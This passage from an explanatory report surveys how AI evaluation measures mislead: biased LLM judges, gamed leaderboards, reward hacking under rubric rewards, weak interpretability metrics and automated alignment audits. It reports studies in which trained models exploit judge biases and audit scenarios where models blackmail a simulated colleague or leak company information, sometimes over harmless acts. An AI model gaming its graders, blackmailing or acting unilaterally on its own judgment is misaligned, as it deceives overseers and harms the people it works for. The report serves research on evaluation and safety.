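2. A program puts the question and the two answers, labelled A and B, into a prompt for the judge. The prompt lists qualities to consider, such as accuracy, depth and creativity, and tells the judge to disregard the order and length of the answers.
3. The judge writes a short explanation and ends with a fixed code for A, B or a tie, which the program reads.
4. The program swaps the two answers and asks again. A model wins only if the judge picks it both times, and conflicting verdicts count as a tie.
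5. When all the questions are done, the program works out each model's win rate.

The swap is necessary because judges have a position bias. Zheng and colleagues had GPT-4 compare pairs of similar answers from GPT-3.5. It gave the same verdict in both orders only 65% of the time, and most of the other verdicts favoured whichever answer came first. Claude-v1, an early Anthropic model, was consistent only 24% of the time. The test was deliberately hard, and even people could not always tell the answers apart. When GPT-4 compared answers from GPT-3.5 with those from the much weaker LLaMA-13B, 99% of its verdicts were consistent.

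Judges also rewarded padding. The team took 23 answers with numbered lists and put a reworded copy of each list in front of the original. GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 rated the padded version higher 91% of the time, compared with 9% for GPT-4. GPT-4 was less reliable in mathematics, where it accepted a wrong answer in 14 of 20 trials, sometimes on problems it could solve by itself. Having it solve the problem first and then showing it that solution as a reference reduced the failures to 3.

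### What the 85% agreement covers

In the best-known result of the MT-Bench research, GPT-4 agreed with people 85% of the time, while people agreed with one another 81% of the time. The votes came from 58 people, mostly graduate students, who compared answers from three commercial models (Claude-v1, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4), the smaller LLaMA-13B, and two models built on it (Alpaca-13B and Vicuna-13B). Both figures cover only the first question of each pair and exclude ties, including cases where GPT-4 changed its verdict when the answers were shown in the opposite order.

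| Who is compared | Ties left out | Ties counted |
|---|---|---|
| Two random guessers | 50% | 33% |
| Two people | 81% | 63% |
| GPT-4 and a person | 85% | 66% |
| The majority of people and a person | 90% | 81% |

GPT-4 agreed with people more often than they agreed with one another, partly because a judge can do this by picking the popular answer, as in the tests of LPIPS. Zheng and colleagues explain this and treat the last row of the table as the upper limit for any judge. GPT-4 came close to that limit excluding ties but was 15 points below it including them.

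Agreement also varied widely around the average, from about 70% for pairs of models with similar win rates to nearly 100% for the most unequal pairs. LLaMA-13B had no training in conversation and lost most of its comparisons, so including it made the judge's task easier. Someone choosing between two good models should expect agreement nearer 70%.

When a labeller's vote differed from GPT-4's, the team's website sometimes showed the labeller GPT-4's explanation. Labellers considered the explanation reasonable in 75% of cases and were willing to change their vote in 34%. This result is hard to interpret, because the explanations may have included points the labellers had missed, but a fluent explanation can also persuade people of a wrong verdict.

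Judges can do much worse outside general conversation. In *AutoMetrics*, Ryan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave two newer models, GPT-4o-mini and Qwen3-32B, the instructions that human raters had received for five tasks. They measured agreement with human feedback by Kendall's τ, a rank correlation that is 0 for random order and 1 for perfect agreement. Agreement ranged from 0.03, for whether programmers accepted a suggested piece of code, to 0.33, for the helpfulness of a chatbot. Without ties, a τ of 0.33 means that the judge puts about 67% of pairs in the right order. Ryan and colleagues got better agreement by generating several judges for each task and weighting them to fit fewer than 100 human ratings. They then used the resulting metric as a reward to improve a system, so the same metric served for both evaluation and training.

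### AlpacaEval and its length correction

AlpacaFarm's win rate became the basis of AlpacaEval, a public leaderboard. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) explain in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* that the designers had built the metric for their own development work. They randomised the order of the answers but did not correct for length, because the people in their data also favoured longer answers. Once other developers were competing for leaderboard places, they could exploit the metric's bias towards longer answers far more than human raters would probably have allowed.

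By 2024, GPT-4 Turbo was both the judge and the baseline against which other models were compared. The baseline's win rate against itself was 50%. Asking it to answer with as much detail as possible raised its win rate to 64.3%, and asking it to be concise lowered it to 22.9%.

The correction uses a statistical model of the judge's choices:

P(judge picks the model's answer) = 1 / (1 + e^−(q + l + d))

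In the formula, q is the model's general quality relative to the baseline, l is the effect of the difference in length, and d is the difficulty of the instruction. The length term levels off, so the tenth extra paragraph adds less than the first. After fitting the formula to the judge's past choices, the program sets l to zero and recalculates the win rate. Suppose q and d add up to 0 and l is 0.6. The judge then picks the longer answer with a probability of 1 / (1 + e^−0.6), or about 65%, and the corrected figure is 50%.

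With the correction, the baseline model's win rate stayed between 41.9% and 51.6% whether it was asked for detail or brevity. The June 2023 version of GPT-4, which wrote short answers, rose 20 places. Open models trained with RLHF fell furthest, which fits the suspicion that some had been exploiting the bias.

Across 38 models, the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors vote on anonymous models, rose from 0.94 to 0.98. The evidence for this improvement is weaker than the evidence that the correction makes the metric harder to exploit. A statistical test gave a p-value of 0.07, above the usual threshold of 0.05, and the 38 models varied widely in quality. The correction also removes only a bias already identified, and it cannot distinguish padding from useful detail.

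### Chatbot Arena as the reference

Dubois and colleagues call the Arena a "silver standard" and acknowledge that its voters may focus on surface features. *Replacing Judges with Juries* (2024), which tests panels of several judge models, goes further and treats Arena votes as ground truth. Faults in the Arena's ranking therefore affect the validation of judges as well as the standing of the ranked models.

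In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined the Arena using records of 2 million comparisons and 243 models. Several of them work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard. Their main complaint was that a few companies could test many versions of a model privately and publish only the best result. Meta tested 27 versions before it released Llama 4. The same companies also received far more of the visitors' prompts and votes. An estimated 19.2% of the data went to Google and 20.4% to OpenAI, compared with 29.7% for 83 open-weight models combined.

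Private testing can raise a rating through luck alone. Suppose a company submits 27 equally good versions and each measured rating has a standard error of 10 points. The highest of the 27 ratings will then be about 20 points too high on average. LMArena replies in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that new votes after the release steadily remove this advantage. It estimates the advantage at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, enough to win 51.6% of comparisons instead of 50%. It also notes that its policy on unreleased models had been public since March 2024 and that any developer could use it.

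Fresh votes correct for luck, as the organisers say. But the 27 versions may also differ in tone, formatting or other qualities that Arena visitors like, and more votes from the same kind of visitor will not correct for that. LMArena considers it a benefit that companies can find the version people like best. This is reasonable if the votes reflect overall quality, but less so if they mainly reflect style. The blogger Simon Willison was disappointed that the Arena's first reply, on social media, skipped the central issue. He thinks letting companies withdraw their weaker scores encourages them to game the ranking and hides useful information about how well they are doing.

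The two sides also disagree about an experiment on training data. Singh and colleagues increased the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70%, and its win rate on the ArenaHard benchmark rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. LMArena objects that ArenaHard is a fixed set of 500 prompts graded by a judge model, so the result does not show what would happen on the Arena itself. The objection is fair, but the result is still evidence that a developer with the right data can double a score on a judge-graded benchmark.

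Singh and colleagues recommended that the Arena publish every score permanently and limit each company to a few private versions at a time. The organisers agreed to a smaller change. If a company has tested more than ten versions in parallel, they will mark the released model's score as provisional until it has 2,000 new votes.

### Judges that favour their own answers and their students

A judge may also rate a model highly because the two are related. In the MT-Bench data, GPT-4's win rate was about 10% higher when it judged itself than when people judged it, and Claude-v1's was about 25% higher, while GPT-3.5 did not favour itself. Zheng and colleagues considered the differences too small and the data too limited to determine whether models favour their own answers.

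In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) tested whether language models favour their own writing because they recognise it. They asked models to distinguish their own summaries from those written by other models or by people, and separately to rate the summaries. They then fine-tuned models to change how well they recognised their own work. The better a model recognised its own summaries, the more strongly it favoured them, in a roughly linear relation. This suggests that the bias depends on recognition, although fine-tuning may have changed the models in other ways.

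Using a judge that is not itself being tested does not fully solve the problem, because developers often train smaller "student" models on text written by a larger one. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) trained students on the output of different large models and then used those large models as judges. The judges tended to favour their own students. The same concern applies when the judge is another version of the model that wrote the training text, or belongs to the same family.

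The MT-Bench research may contain an early example of a model learning a style its grader favours. Zheng and colleagues trained a small LLaMA model on 3,000 conversations chosen to include several replies by GPT-4. GPT-4's rating of the model rose from 2.74 to 5.95 out of 10, almost matching the 6.00 it gave a version trained on the full collection of conversations. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam that needs no judge, the model's score rose only from 35.2 to 37.3, compared with 47.1 for the full collection. The team concluded that a little data can quickly teach a model a style that GPT-4 favours. The small model may also have become much better at conversation, but only GPT-4 graded these versions, so the experiment cannot separate the two explanations.

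### From medical rubrics to rubric rewards

A rubric is a list of explicit criteria written in advance for a judge to apply, whereas a judge that gives one overall verdict has to choose its own criteria. *Seeing the Forest and the Trees* (2026), a survey of rubric-based rewards, traces the idea to education, where examiners used separate criteria to limit the halo effect, the tendency for a general impression to influence every mark.

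HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, applies rubrics to 5,000 medical conversations. Physicians wrote the criteria for each conversation, and a judge model decides whether the last answer meets each one. OpenAI checked the judge by comparing its decisions with those of physicians, and also measured how well the physicians agreed with one another. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) report that GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 each scored between 79 and 81 out of 100 for agreement with human graders in medicine and science, which is within the range of agreement between physicians on HealthBench. These checks validate the judge's decisions on single criteria, but whether a high total means a good answer depends on the criteria themselves.

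In the same year, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues moved this kind of grading into training with *Rubrics as Rewards*. Reinforcement learning had worked well for mathematics and code, where a program can check the result, and rubrics promised something similar for questions without a single right answer. The version used by Mahmoud and colleagues calculates the reward as

reward = (weight of desired criteria met + weight of faults avoided) / total weight

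For example, a rubric for a question about chest pain might give an answer 5 points for telling the user to call an ambulance, 3 for asking how long the pain has lasted and 2 for not recommending an unnecessary drug. An answer that meets only the first and last criteria would get a reward of (5 + 2) / 10 = 0.7.

Adding up points treats the criteria as interchangeable, so enough minor strengths can outweigh a dangerous mistake. Some developers therefore reward an answer only if it meets every criterion. Gunjal and colleagues also tried giving the judge the whole rubric and asking for a single score. *Seeing the Forest and the Trees* reports that this worked better than adding up separate decisions, but a single score makes it harder to see why an answer scored as it did.

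### Training on one judge and testing with another

By 2026 several groups were asking how much of the improvement on a training judge other judges would confirm. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a simple way to think about the problem:

judge's score = true quality + bias + noise

Training exploits a judge model when it raises the judge's average bias instead of the quality of the outputs. Scoring the outputs with a second judge reveals any bias that only the first judge has. But if the two judges share a bias, as translation metrics trained on the same ratings can, the second judge's scores still overstate the real improvement.

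Mahmoud, Gunjal and colleagues at Scale AI trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on medical and scientific questions. The reward came from a weaker judge, GPT-4o-mini, in some runs and a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B, in others. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 graded the same answers with the same rubrics but had no influence on training. Before training, GPT-4o-mini agreed with the panel's majority on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of scientific ones, while GPT-OSS-120B agreed with it on 92% of both.

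Every 25 training steps, the team took the criteria for which the model had newly earned credit and measured the share that all three panel members rejected. With the weaker judge, this share grew from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the stronger judge, it stayed between 15% and 28% and did not grow. The weaker judge made ordinary mistakes, such as giving credit when an answer met half of a two-part criterion or stayed on topic without making the required point. The stronger judge made the same kinds of mistake about a seventh as often.

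The difference also appeared on HealthBench, whose questions and rubrics were not used in training. The model trained with the weaker judge reached its best score, 0.293, at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The model trained with the stronger judge was still improving at the end of training, when it scored 0.316.

A stronger judge did not fix the rubrics, however. When panel members used the rubrics to compare the medical model trained on the stronger judge with the original model, they chose the trained model on 85.8% of prompts. When they judged the same answers without the rubrics, they chose the original model on 78.4%. The table shows how their ratings without rubrics changed, on a scale from 1 to 7.

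| Quality | Change after training |
|---|---|
| Completeness | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | −0.85 |
| Relevance | −1.10 |
| Conciseness | −2.91 |
| Overall quality | −1.02 |

Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that the rubrics were one cause of the decline. About 90% of the points were for including something, such as a fact or a warning, and only 9% were for being correct or leaving something out. Listing what a good answer should contain is much easier than listing every way it could go wrong. The trained model wrote longer answers with more claims, and more of the claims were false. The evidence is correlational, and the team has not yet tested whether rubrics with more penalties would prevent the decline. HealthBench's rubrics also favor inclusion, with 76% of the weight on content that should be present, so a rising HealthBench score does not rule out the same problem.

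Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, found a similar divergence with a newer model, Qwen3-8B. GPT-4o-mini again provided the reward, and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs 20 times as much to run, scored the answers every 20 steps. On the hard part of HealthBench, the scores from both judges rose at first. The score from Claude peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then fell, while the score from GPT-4o-mini kept rising to 72%. On a set of research questions, the score from Claude fell from a peak of 67.5% to about 46% by step 600.

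A constant difference in strictness between the judges could not produce this pattern, because it would shift one curve up or down without changing its shape. Yang and colleagues concede that Claude's errors might have changed as the answers changed. But the answers support their interpretation. Late in training, they consisted largely of repeated headings and placeholder lists, and every answer to the research questions reached the length limit.

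Their remedy is to leave out a random 30% to 50% of the criteria at each training step, so that a trick that satisfies one criterion does not earn a reward every time. All the answers to a prompt are still scored on the same criteria, so the comparison between them stays fair. On the research questions, the final score was about 53% with half the criteria left out, compared with 46% with none left out. The score still fell by 16 points from its peak, so the method slows the decline but does not stop it. The team ran each setting only once.

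Choosing when to stop training may matter as much as changing the reward. As with reward models, the training score can't be used to make this choice, because it was highest at or near the end of every run by Mahmoud and colleagues. They devised a signal that needs no second judge. The model writes answers with the rubric in view, and a program compares the probability the model assigns to those answers with and without the rubric. The difference shrinks as the model learns what the rubric asks for. When it stopped shrinking, the panel's score had usually stopped rising too, and the signal's best value was never more than 100 steps from the panel's highest score. The signal can show when the model has stopped learning from the rubric, but not whether the rubric describes a good answer.

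Neither group had people grade the trained models' answers, although the AlpacaFarm team had done so in 2023. A small human check need not take much work. In *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026), where judge models supplied both the reward and the test scores, the three authors rated 150 answers from 11 models without knowing the judge's score or the stage of training. The judge's agreement with them was 0.786 on a scale where 1 is perfect, and their agreement with one another was 0.807. The judge ranked the answers much as the authors did but tended to rate some harmful ones as milder, so they used its scores only to track changes during training, not to measure absolute levels of harm.

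## Reconstruction error and sparsity as measures of interpretability

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability study a neural network's internal activations to work out how it produces its outputs. Many of them use sparse autoencoders, small networks that represent those activations with a few features out of many thousands, in the hope that each feature stands for one concept. Nobody has a list of the concepts a language model uses, so developers cannot train an autoencoder to find them. They train it to reconstruct the activations accurately from few features, and they soon began to rank new designs by the same two criteria.

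### How a sparse autoencoder works

A neuron, one of the units in each layer of a language model, can respond to several unrelated kinds of text. This makes it hard to interpret a model by the simplest method, which is to find out what each neuron responds to. *Towards Monosemanticity*, by Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) at Anthropic, describes a neuron that responds to a mixture of academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. One proposed explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by using a different combination of neurons for each concept. This can work if only a few concepts are present at a time.

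A sparse autoencoder is meant to undo this packing. An encoder turns the activations x into a much longer list h, most of whose entries are zero. A decoder then tries to rebuild x from that list:

h = ReLU(W_E × x + b_E)

x̂ = W_D × h + b_D

Training sets the weights W and the constants b, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each entry of h is the strength of one feature, and each column of W_D is that feature's direction, the pattern of activations it stands for. The language model stays fixed while the autoencoder learns to minimise

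loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (h₁ + h₂ + h₃ + …)

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is a sparsity penalty on the total strength of the active features, and λ sets its weight.

Suppose that x is (3, 4) and the autoencoder has three features, with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). It can rebuild x perfectly from the first two at strengths 3 and 4, or from the third alone at strength 5. With λ = 0.1, the loss is 0.7 in the first case and 0.5 in the second, so training favours the single feature. If the language model uses (0.6, 0.8) to represent, say, Arabic script, the autoencoder has found a real concept, but the loss would be just as low if the direction meant nothing.

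### From training loss to yardstick

To compare autoencoders, researchers plot the reconstruction error against the average number of active features, called L0, and look for the design with the smallest error at each L0. Many add a third measure, loss recovered, which shows how well the language model still predicts text when the autoencoder's copy replaces the real activations:

loss recovered = (H_copy − H_zero) / (H_original − H_zero)

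Each H is the language model's cross-entropy, the logarithm of its perplexity. H_original is measured with the real activations, H_copy with the copy in their place, and H_zero with zeros in their place. A perfect copy scores 1, and a copy no better than zeros scores 0.

Loss recovered can be high even when the damage is considerable, because zeros are such a poor substitute. If H_original is 3, H_zero is 10 and H_copy is 3.35, loss recovered is 6.65 / 7, or 95%, but the increase of 0.35 in cross-entropy (in natural logarithms) makes perplexity about 42% higher.

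Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) report in *SAEBench* that the trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction accuracy became the main measure in papers on new designs, while results on interpretability were often secondary or inconclusive. Reconstruction and sparsity had thus moved from training signal to evaluation standard, as perplexity had. The trade-off is easy to measure and needs no labels, but a useless autoencoder can score well on it. An autoencoder with unlimited features could store a separate feature for every activation it might receive and so reconstruct each one perfectly with a single active feature, but those features would explain nothing.

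### What the early papers checked

Bricken and colleagues found no satisfactory single number to guide their work, so they combined reconstruction error with manual inspection, counts of how often features were active, and artificial data whose true features they knew. They did not treat the training loss as proof of success.

"Towards Monosemanticity" describes autoencoders trained on a language model with one layer and 512 neurons. One member of the team scored 412 samples from 162 features and neurons without knowing which were which. Samples from features had a median score of 12, and the team considered anything above 8 quite interpretable. The median neuron scored 0, meaning the annotator could not even guess what the neuron represented.

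One autoencoder feature was active mostly on Arabic script, which made up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the feature was active. Removing the feature made the language model worse at predicting Arabic characters. This is stronger evidence of interpretability than accurate reconstruction, because the autoencoder is trained without information about how later parts of the language model use the activations.

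Bricken and colleagues reported that the autoencoder they studied most, which had 4,096 features, recovered 79% of the loss, while one with 131,072 features recovered 94.5%. They warned readers to take both figures with "a significant grain of salt", partly because they expected each further gain to need more and more features.

Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) scored the interpretability of features automatically in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*. GPT-4 described each feature from texts that activated it, and GPT-3.5 used the description to predict the feature's activity on other texts. The score was the correlation between predicted and actual activity. In early layers, the autoencoder's features scored far higher than single neurons, random directions and two standard statistical decompositions, but in the last layer they scored hardly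 any higher. When they replaced the activations in one layer of a small model with the autoencoder's reconstruction, perplexity rose from 25 to 40, so the reconstruction had lost information that the model used.

These checks support the claim that autoencoders can find interpretable features. They do not show that an autoencoder with better reconstruction has better features, which researchers assumed when they ranked designs by the trade-off between reconstruction error and sparsity.

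### SAEBench

The sparsity penalty can itself make a feature less reliable. Suppose one feature stands for words beginning with S and another for the word "snake". The autoencoder needs both to describe "snake" accurately, unless it builds the S direction into the "snake" feature. Then it needs only that feature and loses no accuracy, so the trade-off score improves. But the S feature no longer activates on "snake", and anyone who relies on it to find words beginning with S will miss that word. Researchers call this feature absorption.

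Karvonen and colleagues tested how often the usual scores are misleading. They trained more than 200 autoencoders of seven designs and graded them on eight metrics, including loss recovered, absorption and an automated interpretability score. One test starts with a classifier that has learned to recognise people's professions partly by their gender, then switches off a few features linked to gender and measures how much the classifier improves. Another tests whether the language model can be made to place Paris in Japan while still giving French as the city's language.

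The Matryoshka design, which learns general and specific features together, ranked fifth of the seven designs on the usual trade-off between reconstruction error and sparsity when fewer than 100 features were active. Yet at typical levels of sparsity, it did best on five of the eight metrics. The original ReLU design recovered the least loss, but with more than 200 active features it was best at identifying a concept from a single feature.

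Larger dictionaries (the sets of features that autoencoders learn) caused a similar conflict. As the number of features grew from about 4,000 to 65,000, scores for loss recovered and automated interpretability generally rose. But absorption got worse in every design, if only slightly in Matryoshka, and most designs became worse at removing the gender bias. A developer who chose the dictionary with the best reconstruction would therefore often have ended up with one that separated concepts less cleanly.

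The ranking of designs is less certain than this general conflict. Matryoshka's advantage on the gender test appeared in Gemma-2-2B, which has about two billion parameters, but not in the much smaller Pythia-160M. The tests also cover only concepts with labelled data, which are a small fraction of any dictionary. Karvonen and colleagues consider a good trade-off necessary but not sufficient, and they advise against merging the eight metrics into one score.

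### Sparse probing and harmful prompts

If features correspond to concepts, they should help with a practical task such as probing, in which a simple classifier is trained on a language model's activations to detect a property of the text. For *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues assembled 113 probing datasets, with questions such as whether a headline ran on the front page. They trained some probes on the 16 or 128 features that differed most between the two classes. The baselines, trained on the raw activations, included logistic regression and four other standard classification methods.

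The team simulated a practitioner who chooses the method that does best on validation data and then applies it to new data. With plenty of training examples, this practitioner chose an autoencoder probe for 14 of the 113 datasets, and average performance was slightly lower than with the baselines alone.

Kantamneni and colleagues had expected autoencoder features to help more in difficult conditions, where a probe on raw activations might learn accidental patterns. They reduced the training data to as few as two examples, made one class rare, and randomly mislabeled up to half the examples. Autoencoders had no meaningful average advantage in any of these conditions. On eight datasets whose test texts were of a different kind from the training texts, autoencoder probes often did worse than logistic regression.

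A clear description of a feature can be misleading. A feature described as "mentions of living rooms" detected the English phrase "living room" almost perfectly, scoring 0.99 on a scale where 0.5 is chance. On French translations the score fell to 0.64, and the feature did not respond to the French phrase at all.

An Anthropic team had earlier reported a slight advantage for sparse autoencoder (SAE) probes on one dataset. Kantamneni and colleagues found that such results depend on the baseline. SAE probes that read only the last token of a text beat the baselines on 2.2% of datasets. This figure rose to 19.6% when the SAE probes could use every token but the baselines could not, and fell to 8.7% once the baselines could too. In *Takeaways from Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, the researchers recall that promising results repeatedly disappeared in this way, although "we really wanted SAEs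 to win".

They also compared eight designs released between October 2023 and December 2024. Newer designs did slightly better at probing, but the trend was not statistically significant. Designers had spent much of that period improving the trade-off, so this is fairly direct evidence that the improvements did little for at least one use. But probing is also a proxy, and Kantamneni and colleagues concede that even a language model's true features might give a probe only a mild advantage.

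Google DeepMind's interpretability team reached a similar result on a safety task. In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues reported training probes to detect harmful intent in users' prompts and testing them on unfamiliar jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting round a model's safeguards. Linear probes on the raw activations were almost perfect, and the autoencoder probes did worse. In an earlier progress update, the team's two main goals had been to scale up autoencoders and study their basic science, but the team now gave basic research on them a lower priority.

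Neel Nanda took part in SAEBench, the probing study and the DeepMind work, so the three sets of findings are not independent. But he and Rajamanoharan had helped to develop sparse autoencoders, which gave them little reason to want negative results.

### Autoencoders on random networks

A network with random weights has learned nothing, so it should score low on a good measure of learned concepts. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on randomised versions of the same models. As a further control, they fed a trained model random noise in place of each token's usual representation.

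To score interpretability, a language model wrote a description of each feature and then judged whether marked words in new texts fitted it. In the largest model, the scores for the trained and randomised versions overlapped, while the noise control scored close to chance. Reconstruction measures were also often similar for trained and randomised models. Loss recovered is not informative here, because a randomised network predicts text very badly whether it uses its real activations or reconstructed ones.

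The random networks still preserve some of the structure of the text. A feature that is active only on the word "file" is easy to describe and predict, but it reveals nothing that the network has learned. Heap and colleagues found that features from randomised models tended to respond to one or a few tokens. In trained models, features responded to a wider range of tokens in later layers, which suggests more abstract concepts. The usual average scores did not show this difference.

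Bricken and colleagues had run a similar control in 2023 by shuffling the weights of their one-layer model. In the shuffled model, they also found many single-word features but could make little sense of the rest, and their automated scores distinguished the trained model from the shuffled one. Heap and colleagues also found a gap in scores for small models, but it was narrower for larger ones. They conclude that a high average score does not prove that an autoencoder has found something real in a trained model, but they do not rule out that it has.

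Artificial data allow a more direct test, because researchers know the true features. In a small example by Heap and colleagues, autoencoders recovered the features almost perfectly, but only within a certain range of penalty strengths. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports another artificial test, in which autoencoders recovered only 9% of the true features. Success on such data evidently depends heavily on the set-up, and nobody knows which set-up most resembles a real language model.

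### Features as aids to exploration

A probe needs labelled examples of something the researcher already wants to find. Defenders of autoencoders argue that the main value of autoencoders is in suggesting what to look for. The probing study contains some of the better examples of this.

One feature seemed to respond to ungrammatical sentences but often did not match the labels in CoLA, a standard test of grammar. Many of the mismatched sentences that CoLA labelled grammatical were in fact ungrammatical. A majority vote of three large language models differed from about 25% of a sample of the labels. Another feature separated human writing from ChatGPT's fairly well but was mostly active on punctuation. The team then noticed that the AI texts in that dataset more often ended in a full stop and the human texts in a space.

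Kantamneni and colleagues later used logistic regression to find both problems too, so the autoencoder was not essential. It was convenient, though, because Neuronpedia, a public website, already has descriptions of many features. An autoencoder also splits a pattern into several features that a researcher can examine separately, while a single probe gives only one direction. The single feature was considerably more accurate than logistic regression on the mislabelled grammar sentences.

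The descriptions need checking, because one feature that identified Italian places almost perfectly was described as "names of researchers and scientific authors". To validate autoencoders for exploration, someone would have to compare how many true discoveries researchers make with and without them. Neither reconstruction error nor sparsity measures that, and Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that SAEBench does not directly capture such insights.

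### The return to individual neurons

The early case for autoencoders rested partly on neurons' poor scores. In October 2026, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, by Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire, argued that researchers had misread that evidence. Cammarata objects that researchers design ever more sophisticated reconstruction objectives while usually ignoring the original network, and estimates that about 90% of neurons have one main job if positive and negative activations are counted separately.

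Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, published by Anthropic, looked at what each neuron adds to a model's output as well as what activates it. One neuron responds to two seemingly unrelated questions, one about password-cracking software and one about the author of a Gospel. In both cases, it makes the answer "John" more likely, referring to John the Ripper in the first and John the Evangelist in the second. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

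A score based only on what activates a neuron would make the "John" neuron look incoherent. Some of the features' advantage in automated comparisons may therefore have come from the choice of test. This does not invalidate the 2023 human ratings, which also took outputs into account and concerned a tiny one-layer model.

Neurons also show that low reconstruction error does not make a representation interpretable. The full set of neurons reproduces a layer's activations exactly, so its error is zero whether or not anyone can understand them. Supporters of neurons therefore have to argue from sparsity and meaning, and they have returned to a version of the trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, kept only the 320 most active of 4,096 neurons per layer for each token in one model, and the model's loss rose by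 just 2.9%.

inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, allowed the same 2.9% rise in 23 open models. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed rose about twentyfold. By share, larger models look sparser, while by number, which is what L0 counts, they look less sparse. A person who wants to trace a prediction neuron by neuron has more to read in the larger model.

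Shone and Dunlap also tested neurons on practical tasks. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, they report that selected neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. The neurons also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in fine-tuned models, a task where the auditor does not know in advance what to label.

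## Automated alignment audits and the scores they produce

In an automated alignment audit, one language model puts another into simulated situations, such as an office job with access to private email, and a judge model scores its behaviour. AI companies developed these audits to explore what new models do. Anthropic now also relies on them to assess each new model's safety, and in December 2026 its chief science officer cited audit scores in an argument about AI policy. The company has also tried training models on situations much like those in its alignment tests, and the results provide some evidence about what a better score means after such training.

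### How an audit works

Anthropic released Petri, an open-source auditing tool, in October 2025. A researcher begins by writing a seed instruction, a plain-language description of what to test. To see whether models will blackmail people to protect their goals, for example, the researcher might ask for a scenario in which the model is "Alex", an email-monitoring system at a fictional company called Summit Bridge.

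An auditor model reads the seed and makes a plan. It writes the standing instructions for the model under test, called the target, then plays the users and invents the tools. If the target searches a company's email, the auditor makes up the emails and returns them. It adapts when the target does something unexpected, and it can return to an earlier point in the conversation to try another approach. It can also write the opening words of the target's reply and see how the target continues.

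When the conversation ends, a judge model reads the transcript and rates it on a list of named dimensions, such as deception of users, sycophancy and cooperation with harmful requests. A broad dimension called "misaligned behaviour" covers concerning conduct of any kind. The judge's ratings run from 1 to 10, and researchers can convert them to a scale from 0 to 1:

score = (rating − 1) / 9

A rating of 4 therefore becomes 0.33. A program averages the scores over all the transcripts, and researchers read the most worrying ones themselves.

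In a first demonstration, Anthropic ran 111 seeds on 14 models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest score for misaligned behaviour, about 0.15, and GPT-5 scored almost the same. The highest scores were about 0.44. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) expanded the library to 181 seeds. The company ran each seed with two auditors and had three judges score every transcript, which gave 1,086 sets of scores per model (181 × 2 × 3).

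The averages depend heavily on the choice of seed scenarios. Suppose a model scores 0.8 in 20 of 100 scenarios and 0 in the rest, for an average of 0.16. If researchers add 100 scenarios that offer no opportunity to misbehave, the average falls to 0.08, even though the model hasn't changed. Anthropic therefore treats the scores as meaningful mainly for comparing models on the same scenarios. A regulator that set a limit of, say, 0.1 would also have to specify the scenarios.

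### The developers' case for audits

Before tools like Petri, researchers had to build each test environment by hand, including its emails and tools, then run the models and read the transcripts. Anthropic argues that people can no longer test models thoroughly enough this way, because models can do so much and work in so many settings. Petri lets a researcher test a new idea with minutes of hands-on effort and run many seeds in parallel. Anthropic also argues that even coarse measurements help developers decide which problems to work on. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) argues that a company cannot claim progress in alignment without measuring it. OpenAI combines fixed tests and adversarial audits with monitoring during training and use.

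Because each run takes little effort, researchers can also change one feature of a scenario at a time. Anthropic did this after noticing that models sometimes leaked information about wrongdoing at a simulated company. The models leaked less often when their instructions gave them less freedom to act, when the company's leaders were not involved and when the wrongdoing was milder. Some models tried to report companies even for harmless acts, such as dumping clean water into the ocean or putting sugar in candy. This suggests that they were partly following a familiar story pattern instead of weighing the harm.

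Other organisations can run the same seeds on new models. The UK AI Security Institute used an early version of Petri to build tests for Claude Sonnet 4.5, and its red team now works on the tool with Meridian Labs, the organisation behind *Inspect Petri*. However, the auditor improvises, so two conversations from the same seed can differ.

Audits are better at revealing bad behaviour than at ruling it out. One transcript is enough to show that a model will sometimes blackmail a simulated colleague, but a clean result leaves considerable doubt. Suppose that none of the 362 transcripts from a full Petri 2.0 run contains a certain behaviour. If the transcripts are independent, the true rate in such scenarios could still be as high as 0.82%, because

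(1 − 0.0082)^362 ≈ 0.05

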